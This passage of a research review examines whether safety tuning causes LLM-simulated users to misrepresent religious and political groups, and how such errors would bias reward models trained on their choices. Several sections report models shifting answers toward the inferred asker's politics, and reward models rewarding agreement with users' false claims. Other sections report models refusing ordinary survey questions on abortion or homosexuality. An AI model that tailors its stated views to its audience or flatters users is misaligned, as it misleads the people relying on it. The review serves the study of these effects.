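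Singapore suits this question because it has large Buddhist, Christian, Muslim, Hindu and non-religious populations. Tan and colleagues used 214 questions from the World Values Survey and had models predict the most common answer in each of 98 groups. The table shows the results for seven small open models before any extra training. The error is the average distance between the predicted answer and the group's most common answer, as a percentage of the scale.

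| Religious group | Correct (%) | Error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Protestant | 50.7 | 24.2 |
| Catholic | 47.4 | 25.6 |
| No religion | 46.9 | 25.5 |
| Hindu | 45.9 | 27.2 |
| Muslim | 45.1 | 27.9 |
| Buddhist | 43.4 | 28.0 |
| Other | 42.7 | 29.1 |

If a secular default caused most of the errors, the models should have been most accurate for people without a religion. They were most accurate for Protestants, and less accurate for Buddhists than for Muslims. Familiarity fits this ranking better, since their training data probably contains more text by and about Protestants than about Singaporean Buddhists. Age and education may also contribute, because the models were generally more accurate for younger people. But only 12 of the 214 questions were about religious values, so large errors on those could barely affect the averages. Tan and colleagues report accuracy by group and refusals by question,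 but they don't compare each group's errors on sensitive and neutral questions.

The refusals are clearer evidence of safety tuning. Llama 3.2 3B gave no usable answer for any of the 98 groups when asked whether homosexuality is justifiable or whether a man may beat his wife. It failed for 95 of the 98 groups on abortion and 88 on sex before marriage, but answered most other questions. Such failures don't always indicate caution, since Sailor2 8B gave no usable answers to questions about how often people use mobile phones. Four OpenAI models, including GPT-4.1, refused only twice in more than 80,000 attempts.

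Llama refused for nearly every group, so its refusals were symmetrical in that sense. But a reward model trained on the resulting data would have no examples about abortion or homosexuality from any group, which matters most to groups that care about those subjects. A generator that does answer can still soften the views it expresses. Czolgowski and Iyasele had no refusals in 31,500 attempts, but they had avoided questions on homosexuality and abortion because of the risk of refusals.

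Newer models seem to know a good deal about national opinion. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, asked four recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, to estimate how people in 40 countries would answer ten survey items. The items included national pride and whether children should learn obedience and religious faith. The models generally placed countries close to their latest surveyed positions, though with a lag of several years, and they rarely reproduced reversals in a country's values. Most large errors in models of this generation therefore can't be explained by ignorance of national averages, although the models may know less about small groups within a country.

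A language model can be better at estimating what a population thinks than at answering as its individual members. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tested both skills on 16 value questions in 63 countries. On a measure where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.04 when it estimated the probability of each answer and 0.27 when it gave one answer per person. The single answers were right 24% of the time, compared with 39% for a simple table of the most common answer for people of each background.

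This gap could arise without sanitization. A model that always gives the most likely answer for a persona will leave out less likely answers, even harmless ones. Either way, the model leaves out the views of minorities within a religious group.

The loss of variety also helps to reconcile two findings that seem to conflict. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, tested models including GPT 5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3.5 on ten countries. Naming a country moved the simulated answers toward that country's values, but not far enough. Chen, Zhu and Zheng found that country explained too much of the variation in simulated answers. Suppose differences between countries account for 10 units of variation among real people, and differences within countries account for 90. If a generator cuts both to 5, the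 countries become more alike, but country explains 50% of the variation instead of 10%.

Abels and colleagues chose nine of their ten countries from the edges of a map of world values, including Sweden, Japan, Ghana and Jordan. When no country was named, the models simulated a typical person whose values fell among those of Europe's Catholic countries. A drift toward that default would make simulated Jordanians too secular and simulated Swedes too traditional. The errors were larger for countries such as Ghana than for Britain. They shrank most for such countries when the persona described an individual's values in words, which suggests that the models would express those values once the persona stated them.

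### Generators with different silences

Models from different countries avoid different subjects. *Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship via Zero-Shot Classification and Its Implications on Political Discourse* (2025) compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with Western ones. DeepSeek-R1 answered most questions on sensitive Chinese politics, such as Tiananmen Square, with ready-made nationalistic replies, and DeepSeek Chat repeatedly refused to respond. The nationalistic replies are a form of substitution, and they would do more harm in preference data than the refusals because a developer could mistake them for the persona's opinion.

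A model's political bias can also depend on the language of the prompt. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) put 1,200 questions drawn from Chinese-language news to DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high in Simplified Chinese, Traditional Chinese and English. DeepSeek-R1's bias toward Chinese state positions weakened in that order and was nearly absent in English. It also appeared in answers about culture and lifestyle. Whether Western models refuse to answer can depend on language too. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* cites an earlier finding that Google's Bard refused to answer 90% of Russian-language questions about Vladimir Putin.

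The political positions a model expresses depend on the language of the prompt as well as the developer's country. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) found that models from different regions judged political figures differently, and that the same model's judgments changed with the language. In *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025), switching from English to Mandarin moved all 11 models, including the American ones, toward pro-Chinese positions. The switch had about as large an effect as the developer's country. That shift might improve the simulation of a user in Beijing. Neither study compared the models' answers with those of real people or had the models play personas, so we don't know how well a Chinese or an American generator would play a Chinese dissident.

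Chinese and Western models are more alike on broader questions of economics and personal freedom. For *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025), Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues gave the Political Compass Test to American, Chinese and Canadian models in 14 languages. The larger models in each family were more left-wing and libertarian in most languages, although answers in Turkish, Polish, Persian and Slovenian often did not follow this trend. The Chinese Qwen3 models answered nearly every item. Combining Chinese and Western generators could therefore fill some gaps on Chinese politics, but it would do little to reduce the leanings they share.

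## Is safety tuning the cause?

Models from different countries and developers share many of the same leanings, so the cause is probably something nearly all of them have in common. That could be safety tuning, but it could also be the similar text they learn from, or instruction and preference training that has little to do with safety. Experiments show that training after pretraining changes how well a model can stand in for people. They don't show how much of that change comes from safety tuning, or whether safety tuning suppresses one side's political views more than the other's.

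### Where current models stand by default

In June 2026 the Washington Post tested six models on more than two dozen political questions, which researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford had designed to resemble what people ask chatbots. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) reports that the model behind ChatGPT gave exclusively right-leaning arguments only once. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, 80% of answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 contained only left-leaning arguments, as did 70% from DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% from Claude Opus 4.8 and 40% from Grok 4.3. The figure was 50% for Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab advertises as conservative, and 7% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which presented both sides in its other answers.

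The Post's test probably exaggerates the lean. The models were told to write no more than 30 words at a ninth-grade level, which leaves little room for a second side. Without those instructions, GPT-5.5 and Claude present both sides far more often. Sorting arguments into left and right was also a problem. One question asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory, and only Gemini offered an argument in favour. Plenty of conservatives oppose wars of conquest, so opposing one is weak evidence that a model leans left. The Decoder adds that some of the right-leaning positions conflict with scientific consensus or universal human rights.

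Still, a lean appears in other formats, including Bućan and colleagues' questionnaire, and it seems fairly stable. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes political quizzes given to seven chatbots, of which only Grok had changed much in response to Washington's shifting politics.

### The person asking

Some of the measured lean may be a response to who the model infers is asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, April 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, on the same questions with different one-line introductions. The introduction described the asker as "a conservative Republican", as "a progressive Democrat" or, by default, as nobody in particular. For 500 survey questions on which the American parties differ most, the researchers checked whether each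 model's answer was closer to those of real Democrats or real Republicans.

By default, the models were closer to Democrats on 70% to 77% of the questions. The conservative introduction cut this to between 14% and 43%, so all six models answered more like Republicans. The progressive introduction raised it only to between 85% and 93%. On average, answers moved eight times as far toward the asker's party after the conservative introduction as after the progressive one. Much of that difference comes from the models starting left of centre, as in Bućan and colleagues' audit.

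Törnberg and Schimmel suspect that the default prompt already implies a left-leaning asker. When they asked the models to describe the likely asker, 94% of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic. On the 30 most partisan questions, the models also guessed which answer the asker wanted to hear. They chose the Democratic answer 75% of the time with the default prompt, 87% when the asker was progressive and 19% when the asker was conservative.

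A further check by the same researchers makes it unlikely that this explains most of the lean. They told the models that the asker was an ordinary American, a student doing civics homework, or a retiree with a mailed survey. If the models were mainly trying to please an imagined academic, the retiree should have received noticeably more conservative answers. The answers moved right by about 0.03, compared with 0.47 for the conservative introduction. The models' guesses about what the asker wanted are also hard to interpret, because each model gave its own answer immediately afterwards and may have attributed that answer to the asker.

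It is also unclear whether the conservative introduction changed the presumed reader or worked as an instruction to answer like a conservative. Törnberg and Schimmel favour the first explanation, partly because the models that began furthest left moved furthest right. But models following such an instruction would end up in roughly the same conservative position wherever they began, so those that began furthest left would also move furthest. Either way, a few words were enough to get recognizably conservative answers from safety-trained models, which is encouraging for simulation.

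The effect is much smaller when a model has to infer a user's politics. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 Americans asked ChatGPT the same election questions in their own accounts, with its memory of past conversations on and off. Preliminary results show that with memory on, the answers moved toward the user's party by a tenth of a standard deviation on average. Even so, a generator playing a persona might soften what it writes for a presumed reader. An experiment could test this by keeping the persona fixed and changing only the description of who will read the answer.

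### Four possible causes

Accommodation to the reader is one of four explanations for why a generator mutes some groups more than others. All four can be true at once, but they predict different things.

| Possible cause | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Base models already misrepresent the same groups in the same direction. |
| Instruction and preference training in general | The errors appear after this training, including on harmless subjects. |
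| Safety tuning in particular | The errors are concentrated on sensitive subjects, and shrink if the developer leaves out the safety examples. |
| Accommodation to the reader | The same persona becomes milder or blunter when the presumed reader changes. |

Preference training can mute a group without any rule about safety. In the standard theory, training a model against a reward changes the probability of each answer y as follows:

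$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Here r is the reward and β is a setting that limits how far the model may move from its starting point. Suppose a simulated conservative would give a blunt answer 60% of the time and a mild one 40%, the reward model scores the mild answer one point higher, and β is 0.5. Training then multiplies the odds of the mild answer by e², or about 7.4, and the blunt answer falls from 60% to 17%. People who merely prefer politeness could have produced that one-point difference.

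If the two answers earned the same reward, their relative probabilities would not change, so the formula produces a political asymmetry only if the reward penalizes one side's typical answers more than the other's. That could happen because the people who rated the answers had political preferences, because conservatives and liberals differ in tone, or because the reward model picked up a political leaning in pretraining. Safety tuning would add a penalty for answers that the developer considers harmful.

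### Before and after tuning

The natural test is to compare a base model with its tuned version. In the best-known early comparison, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) gave questions from Pew surveys to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and compared the answers with those of American demographic groups. The base models' answers were closest to those of people with lower incomes and moderate politics. The answers of the OpenAI models tuned with human feedback were closer to those of liberal, educated and well-off people. These models are long obsolete, but the result suggests that pretraining was not the only source of the tuned models' lean. Ball and colleagues' small models also shifted with tuning, from the populist right toward both mainstream conservatives and the left.

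Most comparisons of this kind change several types of training at once. A difference between the two versions therefore shows that something after pretraining caused it, but not which type of training was responsible. The pattern of errors sometimes offers a clue.

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, ran the broadest comparison. They combined 20 collections of human answers, from opinion surveys to moral dilemmas and gambles, and had 45 models predict how a group of people would divide among the options. The score is

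$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{TVD}(P,Q)}{\mathrm{TVD}(P,U)}\right)$$

where P is the human distribution of answers, Q is the model's prediction and U is an even split among the options. TVD, the total variation distance, is the share of answers that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. A perfect prediction scores 100, and a prediction no better than an even split scores 0. In practice, the researchers averaged the denominator over each collection of questions, because the formula breaks down when people really do split evenly. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8.

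In 13 pairs of base and tuned models, the effect of tuning depended on how much people disagreed. Tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where nearly everyone gave the same answer. The benefit shrank steadily as opinions became more divided, and turned into a loss at a normalized entropy of about 0.8, which for a question with two answers means a split of roughly 76 to 24. Many political questions divide people more evenly than that, and a pluralistic reward model most needs good data on those questions.

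Hu and colleagues then estimated how much of the effect came from tuned models spreading their predictions over fewer answers. They fitted two equations, with X equal to 1 for a tuned model and 0 for a base model:

$$M = \alpha_1 + aX + \text{controls}$$

$$Y = \alpha_2 + c'X + bM + \text{controls}$$

M is the entropy of the model's prediction, which is higher when the prediction is more spread out, and Y is its score. The controls are model family, question source and the amount of human disagreement. Tuning lowered the entropy by 0.11 (a), and each unit of entropy raised the score by 15.6 points (b), so the narrowing lowered the score by about 1.7 points (a × b). With entropy held constant, tuning raised the score by 6.5 points (c′), which Hu and colleagues attribute to better understanding of instructions and personas. Overall, tuning raised the score by 4.7 points.

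This analysis is called causal, but it assumes that nothing left out of the equations affects both the entropy and the score. One possible problem is that the researchers read the base models' predictions directly from the probabilities of the answer letters, but asked the tuned models to write out percentages. They had good reason to switch, because tuned models did worse with the first method, but the switch could account for some of the apparent narrowing. Simulated users who pick one answer at a time use neither method, so narrowing could do more or less harm in preference data.

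The OLMo 2 models can be examined more closely because their developer released a version from each stage of training. The table shows their scores at three sizes, in billions of parameters.

| Stage | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.6 | 13.8 | 15.9 |
| After training on example replies | −11.4 | −20.5 | 11.3 |
| After preference training | −19.6 | 9.4 | 19.8 |
| Final version | −21.4 | 9.6 | 18.3 |

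Training on example replies lowered the score at every model size. Preference training then lowered the smallest model's score further but raised the scores of the two larger models. These results count against preference training as the only cause, and they show that the answer can depend on the model. No stage consists only of safety tuning, and the scores cover topics as varied as lotteries and jokes, so the table can't show how safety tuning affected political answers.

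Further training doesn't have to narrow a model's predictions. Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, scored 8.5, compared with 1.2 for its base model and 16.6 for the ordinary tuned version. But unlike the ordinary version, it did better on questions that divided people than on those where they agreed. The behavior that training rewards seems to matter more than whether a model was trained further.

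*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) offers another clue about what tuning rewards. The researchers had 120 pairs of base and tuned models predict 10,050 decisions that people made in games lasting several rounds, such as bargaining over money or the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The base model predicted better in 213 of 235 usable comparisons. When people made a single decision, the tuned model usually predicted better, by 57 comparisons to 14 in one-round games and 62 to 28 in choices between lotteries. Even in the bargaining games, tuned models were better at predicting the first round (61 to 32), while base models were better at predicting later rounds (82 to 4).

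So tuned models had not simply become worse at predicting people. Shapira and colleagues argue that tuning trains a model to predict behaviour that people approve of, such as fairness and cooperation. But real players bluff, hold grudges and retaliate once a game has a history. The prompt format doesn't explain the result, because base models still won five times as often as tuned models when both received the same plain text. Assigning a selfish persona didn't remove the base models' advantage either.

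Political arguments also build on earlier exchanges. An angry reply to an opponent is more like retaliation than an opening offer, so tuned models may underestimate how often people write angry replies. That would make partisans on both sides appear milder than they are, especially on whichever side was angrier in the sample. But Shapira and colleagues tested no political material, and a preference for fairness could come from ordinary preference training as easily as from safety tuning.

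### What tuning leaves inside the model

If tuning had erased a model's knowledge of partisan views, no persona could restore them. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, looked for that knowledge in Llama 3.1 8B before and after tuning. The model processes text in 32 layers, each representing the text as a list of 4,096 numbers. Tam ran 190,491 tweets by members of Congress through the tuned model and trained a simple classifier at each layer to identify the author's party from these numbers. At layer 18, the classifier ranked a random Republican tweet to the right of a random Democratic one about 94% of the time.

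The classifier supplies a direction, ω, in the space of those numbers. The partisan score of any text is how far its representation h lies along that direction:

$$s = h \cdot \omega$$

Tam scored 84 unfinished sentences in both versions of the model. Most of the sentences were on political, historical or scientific subjects, such as "Abortion access in America should be...", and a few were on everyday ones, such as how to cook a steak. Positive scores are on the Republican side. The scores ran from −0.50 to 1.25 in the base model and from −0.01 to 0.39 in the tuned one, a range less than a quarter as wide. One sentence about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had the highest base score. The standard deviation, which is less sensitive to a single case, fell by a factor of more than three.

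The completions changed in the same way. The base model continued the sentence about the Heritage Foundation in the foundation's own voice, and did the same for the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil-rights group with a liberal reputation. The tuned model described both organizations from outside and listed their positions. The base model attacked Medicare for All, a proposal for public health insurance, and argued for a right to abortion. The tuned model was neutral on both. In these examples, tuning reduced both left-wing and right-wing advocacy.

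Tam trained the classifier on the tuned model and points out that a base model's score on the same axis can't be read as Republican or Democratic. The tuned model's narrower range of scores shows that it represents these sentences more alike along this axis, but not that tuning removed equal amounts of left-wing and right-wing opinion. Nearly all of the tuned model's scores were on the Republican side, although its text was neutral. Tam traces most of this offset to the average of the congressional tweets, and part of the rest to a formal, list-making style that was more common in Republican tweets.

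Tam also tried to push the models toward partisan text. Tam broke the layer's activity into 32,768 smaller features, found five that matched recognizable political themes, and added two of them to the models' internal state as they wrote. When Tam added the feature for anti-Biden rhetoric, the base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the tuned model described them neutrally. Yet in earlier work, pushing along the whole partisan direction had reversed the tuned model's stances. Tam concludes that tuning left the partisan structure in place but disconnected it from what the model normally writes.

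A persona can reconnect a model's political associations with its associations of good and bad. *Persona Perspectives* (Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee, 2026) examined the same tuned Llama model and seven others. It measured where more than 9,000 common words fell on two scales, one from liberal to conservative and the other from bad to good. Without a persona, the two scales were unrelated in the Llama model (r = 0.02). When a one-line prompt told the model to respond as a liberal Democrat, words closer to "liberal" were also closer to "good" (r = 0.75). When told to respond as a conservative Republican, the model linked "conservative" with "good" about as strongly (r = 0.79).

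Neither study supports the idea that tuning leaves a model unable to represent conservatives. If a simulated conservative is too mild, the problem is more likely in how the model turns its internal representations into an answer. But both studies looked mainly at internal states, so they don't establish how strongly a model will argue for a view in writing.

### Are some political positions treated like villains?

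Safety tuning should make villains harder for a model to play. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 800 fictional characters at four moral levels. Eighteen leading models, some of them the same model with and without extended reasoning, were given a character's profile and a scene to continue. Other language models deducted points for anything out of character. The average score was 3.21 for heroes, 3.14 for good people with flaws, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the drop came between flawed good people and egoists, who are selfish but not truly malicious.

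The models didn't always make villains nicer. In a scene where two scheming rulers were supposed to manipulate each other, Claude Opus 4.1 had them shout insults and threats. A safety-trained generator might similarly replace a calculating political operator's strategy with anger. This would look like exaggeration rather than softening, although both could have the same cause.

Yi and colleagues blame safety tuning, but their evidence is indirect. They tested no base models and didn't measure how much safety tuning each model had received. They point out that Claude models, which have a reputation for strict safety tuning, ranked low at playing villains. But DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max ranked below every Claude model. Loyal heroes also lost slightly more points than cruel villains, so how moral a trait is doesn't closely predict how hard it is to play.

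SimBench, which compares models' predictions with real people's answers, gives some support to the idea that safety tuning is the cause. Even the best models often did worse than an even split across the possible answers when predicting agreement with Machiavellian statements or conspiracy theories. However, they also did badly at predicting how funny people find jokes, which need not involve safety. GPT-4.1 scored an unusually high 61.9 at predicting answers to a questionnaire about right-wing authoritarianism, which seems to count against a general inability to simulate the authoritarian right. But people who volunteer for online personality tests may mostly reject authoritarian statements, in which case a model that expected rejection would score well.

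Kozlowski and colleagues come closest to testing a separate question, whether models treat some political positions as immoral. They trained classifiers on the internal activity of a model with no persona to distinguish acceptable everyday actions from unacceptable ones. One pair contrasted telling a supervisor honestly that you are ill with lying about it to avoid a shift. They then applied the classifiers to 300 actions on contested subjects such as abortion, gun ownership and labour unions. When the model had no persona, the classifiers labelled as acceptable nearly all the actions that liberals would be expected to endorse.

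If the model held a fixed moral objection to conservative positions, it should have objected under every persona, but it didn't. Depending on the classifier, the typical conservative action had a 3% to 21% probability of being acceptable under the liberal persona and a 67% to 97% probability under the conservative one. Another model, GPT-5 mini, had decided which side would endorse each action, so some of the labels may be caricatures. The model being tested did hold back on some factual claims, and rarely denied climate change even when playing a conservative. Training for accuracy could explain that as well as moral disapproval could, but either way, real conservatives who doubt climate change would be missing from the data.

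Other results count against a simple link between right-wing views and villainy. Bućan and colleagues' models came closer to an extreme authoritarian target than to an extreme libertarian one, at least when choosing from fixed answers. The refusals described earlier fit the idea better, since Claude Haiku and Llama 4 Scout refused conservative users more often than liberal ones and were most cautious about abortion. But a developer might have taught a model to avoid the subject of abortion because it is controversial, without teaching it that either side is wicked.

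A convincing test would tune two copies of one base model with the same instruction and preference data, adding safety examples for only one of them. Both versions would then write for left-wing and right-wing personas whose real counterparts are equally far from the model's default position. Some positions should be ones the model rates as immoral without a persona, such as a left-wing defence of political violence or a right-wing call to strip a minority of its rights. Others should be morally unremarkable, such as higher or lower business taxes. If safety tuning makes the model treat certain positions as villainous, the version with safety examples should soften the immoral positions on both sides but not the tax positions. If it also softened the case for lower taxes but not the case for higher ones, moral disapproval would be a poor explanation, and the safety examples should be checked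 for a political slant.

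## How would the asymmetry change what a reward model learns?

A reward model learns only from which answers users chose, so a muted preference affects it the same way whether safety tuning or something else muted it. The size of the effect depends on the type of error, how the developer combines different users' choices, and which answers were on offer. Simple arithmetic shows the direction and rough size of each effect.

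### An illustration

The following example is invented, including its numbers. Users compare a right-leaning and a left-leaning answer to a question about immigration. Half the users are conservatives, who prefer the right-leaning answer with probability 0.8, and half are liberals, who prefer it with probability 0.2. By default, without a persona, the generator picks the right-leaning answer 20% of the time, the same rate as the liberals.

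If a share Q of all recorded choices favours the right-leaning answer, a Bradley-Terry reward model with enough data will score that answer above the other by

$$\text{gap} = \ln\frac{Q}{1-Q}$$

A positive gap favours the right-leaning answer. With accurate data, Q is 0.5 and the gap is zero, because the two groups balance. The table shows the effects of different generator errors.

| Error | Conservatives choosing right (%) | Liberals choosing right (%) | All recorded choices (%) | Reward gap |
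|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 | 50.0 | 0 |
| Substitution in 20% of cases, both groups | 68 | 20 | 44.0 | −0.24 |
| Dropped refusals, Llama 4 Scout's rates | 80 | 20 | 48.3 | −0.07 |
| Dropped refusals, Llama 3.1 8B's rates | 80 | 20 | 47.2 | −0.11 |
| Exaggerated conservatives | 95 | 20 | 57.5 | +0.30 |

### Equal substitution, unequal harm

In the substitution row, the liberals' choices don't change, because their view already matches the default. The conservatives' own reward gap falls from 1.39 to 0.75, and a reward model trained on everyone's choices now scores the left-leaning answer higher.

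When both groups have the same substitution rate s, the pooled share moves that fraction of the way from the users' true average to the default D:

$$Q = \bar{P} + s\,(D - \bar{P})$$

Here the true average is 0.5 and the default is 0.2, so a rate of 20% lowers the share by 0.06. A generator with a default of 0.8 would reverse the sign of the gap, to +0.24. If the default were 0.5, the pooled gap would stay at zero even though the generator would be muting both groups.

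The error can also reverse a majority. If conservatives made up 60% of the users, the right-leaning answer would receive 56% of the choices in accurate data. Substitution would reduce this to 48.8%, and the reward model would prefer the left-leaning answer even though most users preferred the right-leaning one.

Random mistakes would weaken both groups' recorded preferences equally. If the generator recorded the opposite of the true choice 20% of the time, conservatives would again choose the right-leaning answer 68% of the time, but liberals would choose it 32% of the time, and the pooled gap would remain zero. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that standard training treats disagreement as noise around a fixed preference. Such training therefore cannot distinguish a conservative whose preferences the generator has muted from one who is undecided. Methods for correcting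 bad labels may not help either. According to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), they mostly assume uniform error rates, whereas errors in preference data usually depend on the prompt.

Collecting more data from the same generator makes the reward model learn the generator's bias more precisely. With 100 choices, chance typically moves the recorded share by about five points, so a drop from 50% to 44% could be an accident. With 10,000 choices, chance typically moves it by only half a point. *ABC-Align* (2026) simulates a similar setup, in which the true reward is a weighted sum of 20 features and a biased model labels the data using weights shifted in one direction. A reward model trained on more of those labels would estimate the shifted weights more precisely.

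A 20% rate is fairly low compared with GPT-6 Sol's rates of 31% to 100% on the five Korean survey questions that substitution could explain. At a 50% rate, the pooled gap in the example would be −0.62.

### What happens to refused answers

The table uses refusal rates from *Framing the Narrative*. Llama 4 Scout refused 13.5% of prompts describing a conservative user and 3.1% of those describing a liberal user. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rates were 34.6% and 21.2%. Rates for personas may differ.

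Dropping the refusals leaves each group's preferences intact but gives conservatives less weight in the total. The effect is small. For Llama 3.1 8B, it equals the effect of substitution in about 9% of cases, and for Llama 4 Scout, in about 6%.

Developers who retry until the generator gives an answer get a complete dataset, but it can be more skewed than one that drops the refusals. If Llama 4 Scout chose at random on the retries, the gap would be −0.06, about the same as when the refusals are dropped. If it fell back on its default instead, the gap would be −0.16, and for Llama 3.1 8B it would be −0.42.

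The table is also based on the assumption that refusals are unrelated to the choice the persona would have made. If Llama 4 Scout instead refused only when the persona would have chosen the right-leaning answer, the pooled gap would be −0.18 rather than −0.07, and the conservatives' gap would fall to 1.20.

### Exaggeration can hide in the average

In the last row of the table, the generator portrays conservatives as more uniform than they are, and the pooled reward model moves right. A developer who had heard that language models lean left might not think to check for this error.

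If the generator exaggerated both groups equally, so that 95% of conservatives and 5% of liberals chose the right-leaning answer, the pooled gap would return to zero, but each group's gap would more than double, from 1.39 to 2.94 points in its preferred direction. A politically balanced average is therefore weak evidence that the data represent either group accurately.

### How far to trust the numbers

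The example treats the default as fixed, but a generator that ignores a persona's precise view may still respond to its political label. In *Framing the Narrative*, telling a model that the user was liberal rather than conservative moved its answers on a five-point scale by 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. If the generator's default for conservatives were to choose the right-leaning answer 40% of the time instead of 20%, substitution at the same rate would produce a gap of −0.16 instead of −0.24, which is a smaller skew in the same direction.

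The calculations also treat each recorded choice as independent, but any mistake in a persona's life story affects all of its choices. A dataset with 200 pairs per persona therefore contains less independent evidence about conservatives than its size suggests.

What a real reward model learns from immigration questions can also affect how it scores answers about policing or religion, and accurate data on one subject could partly correct errors on another. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) avoids this complication by assuming unlimited data and a reward model that can learn any set of scores, but warns that real training may depart from its predictions.

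Finally, the example assumes that the reward model has no political lean before it is trained on the choices. Reward models usually start from a pretrained language model, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that training on the same preference data produced different values when the starting model changed. An existing lean could add to the skew in the data or offset it.

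### From a reward gap to a chatbot's answers

A small reward gap can have a large effect on a chatbot, depending on how the developer uses the scores. Suppose the chatbot starts with the same lean as the generator and gives the right-leaning answer 20% of the time. The developer trains it using the reward formula from the previous section with β set to 0.5, where β limits how far the model can move.

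| Reward model | Right-leaning answers, accurate data (%) | Right-leaning answers, 20% substitution (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One score for everyone | 20 | 13 |
| Separate score for conservatives | 80 | 53 |

Even accurate data don't change the chatbot's lean if the reward model learns one score for everyone, because tied answers receive the same reward. If it learns a separate score for conservatives, a chatbot that usually gives them the answer they prefer will do so about half the time after substitution. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that the result depends on the starting model as well as the learned scores.

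Another common method is best-of-N, in which the chatbot writes N answers and the developer's software keeps the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so a gap of −0.01 has the same effect as a gap of −0.24. If the chatbot gives the right-leaning answer 20% of the time and writes four answers, the software keeps a right-leaning one only when all four lean right, which happens 0.16% of the time. This assumes that answers on the same side receive identical scores. Variation in quality would make the result less extreme.

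Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia tested whether the sign of a reward gap predicts how answers change. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and for each one they scored 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers higher average scores on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. As N increased, choosing the highest-scoring of N answers (best-of-N) made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest. The experiment tested agreement with false claims, not political lean, but their mathematical result applies to any measurable feature of an answer.

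### Answers that nobody could choose

So far the users have had a right-leaning answer to choose. If the generator writes two left-leaning answers instead, the users' choices don't show how much conservatives would like a right-leaning one. The reward model's score for a right-leaning answer will then depend on the model it started from and on what it learned from other questions.

Zhang and colleagues found that such gaps are common when models write the answers in the ordinary way. They sampled sets of four answers to everyday questions from each of 21 models. On average, only 15% of the sets contained an answer that expressed traditional values, and 30% contained one that emphasised security over self-expression.

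The researchers also tested whether the missing answers prevent training from working. A GPT-4o judge chose the answer that best expressed a given value, such as traditional values, and the researchers trained Llama models on these choices using four methods, including direct preference optimisation. The same judge then compared the trained models with the originals. With ordinary sets of answers, the trained models won only slightly more often than chance, even when the answers came from 21 different models. When the researchers asked a single model to write four answers expressing diverse values, the trained models won about 70% to 90% of the time.

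This is strong evidence about the candidate answers because the judge and the training methods stayed the same. It doesn't measure the effect of inaccurate personas, since the judge applied a stated value rather than imitating anyone.

Uneven candidate sets can skew the scores even when they include every view. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that when users disagree, a pooled Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by Borda count. This voting rule ranks each answer by its average share of wins against the others, so an answer's rank depends on which other answers it is compared with.

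Suppose the accurate data also includes a weaker version of the left-leaning answer, and users compare every pair equally often. They split evenly between the right-leaning answer and each left-leaning one, but 70% of both groups prefer the better left-leaning answer to the weaker one. The better left-leaning answer then wins 60% of its comparisons, while the right-leaning answer wins 50%. The reward model scores the better left-leaning answer 0.27 points higher than the right-leaning one, although users are evenly divided between the two. A generator that writes several answers from its own side and one from the other can produce this skew even if the data records every user's choice accurately.

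A badly written answer can also lower its side's average reward. Suppose nine right-leaning answers each win 56% of their comparisons with the same left-leaning answer, and a tenth, a caricature, wins 5%. Right-leaning answers win 51% of the comparisons overall, but their average reward is 0.08 points lower than the left-leaning answer's. This happens because the reward formula uses a logarithm, so one lopsided defeat can outweigh several narrow wins.

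### What pluralistic reward models can repair

Giving each group its own score removes the errors caused by pooling. In the example with accurate data, a single answer for everyone matches users' preferences half the time, while separate answers for conservatives and liberals match them 80% of the time. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) shows more generally that choosing separately for each user does at least as well, on average, as the best single choice for everyone.

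Separate scores also solve the weighting problem caused by dropped refusals, if the refusals are unrelated to the persona's choice. Conservatives may supply fewer pairs, but those pairs still show an 80% preference for the right-leaning answer.

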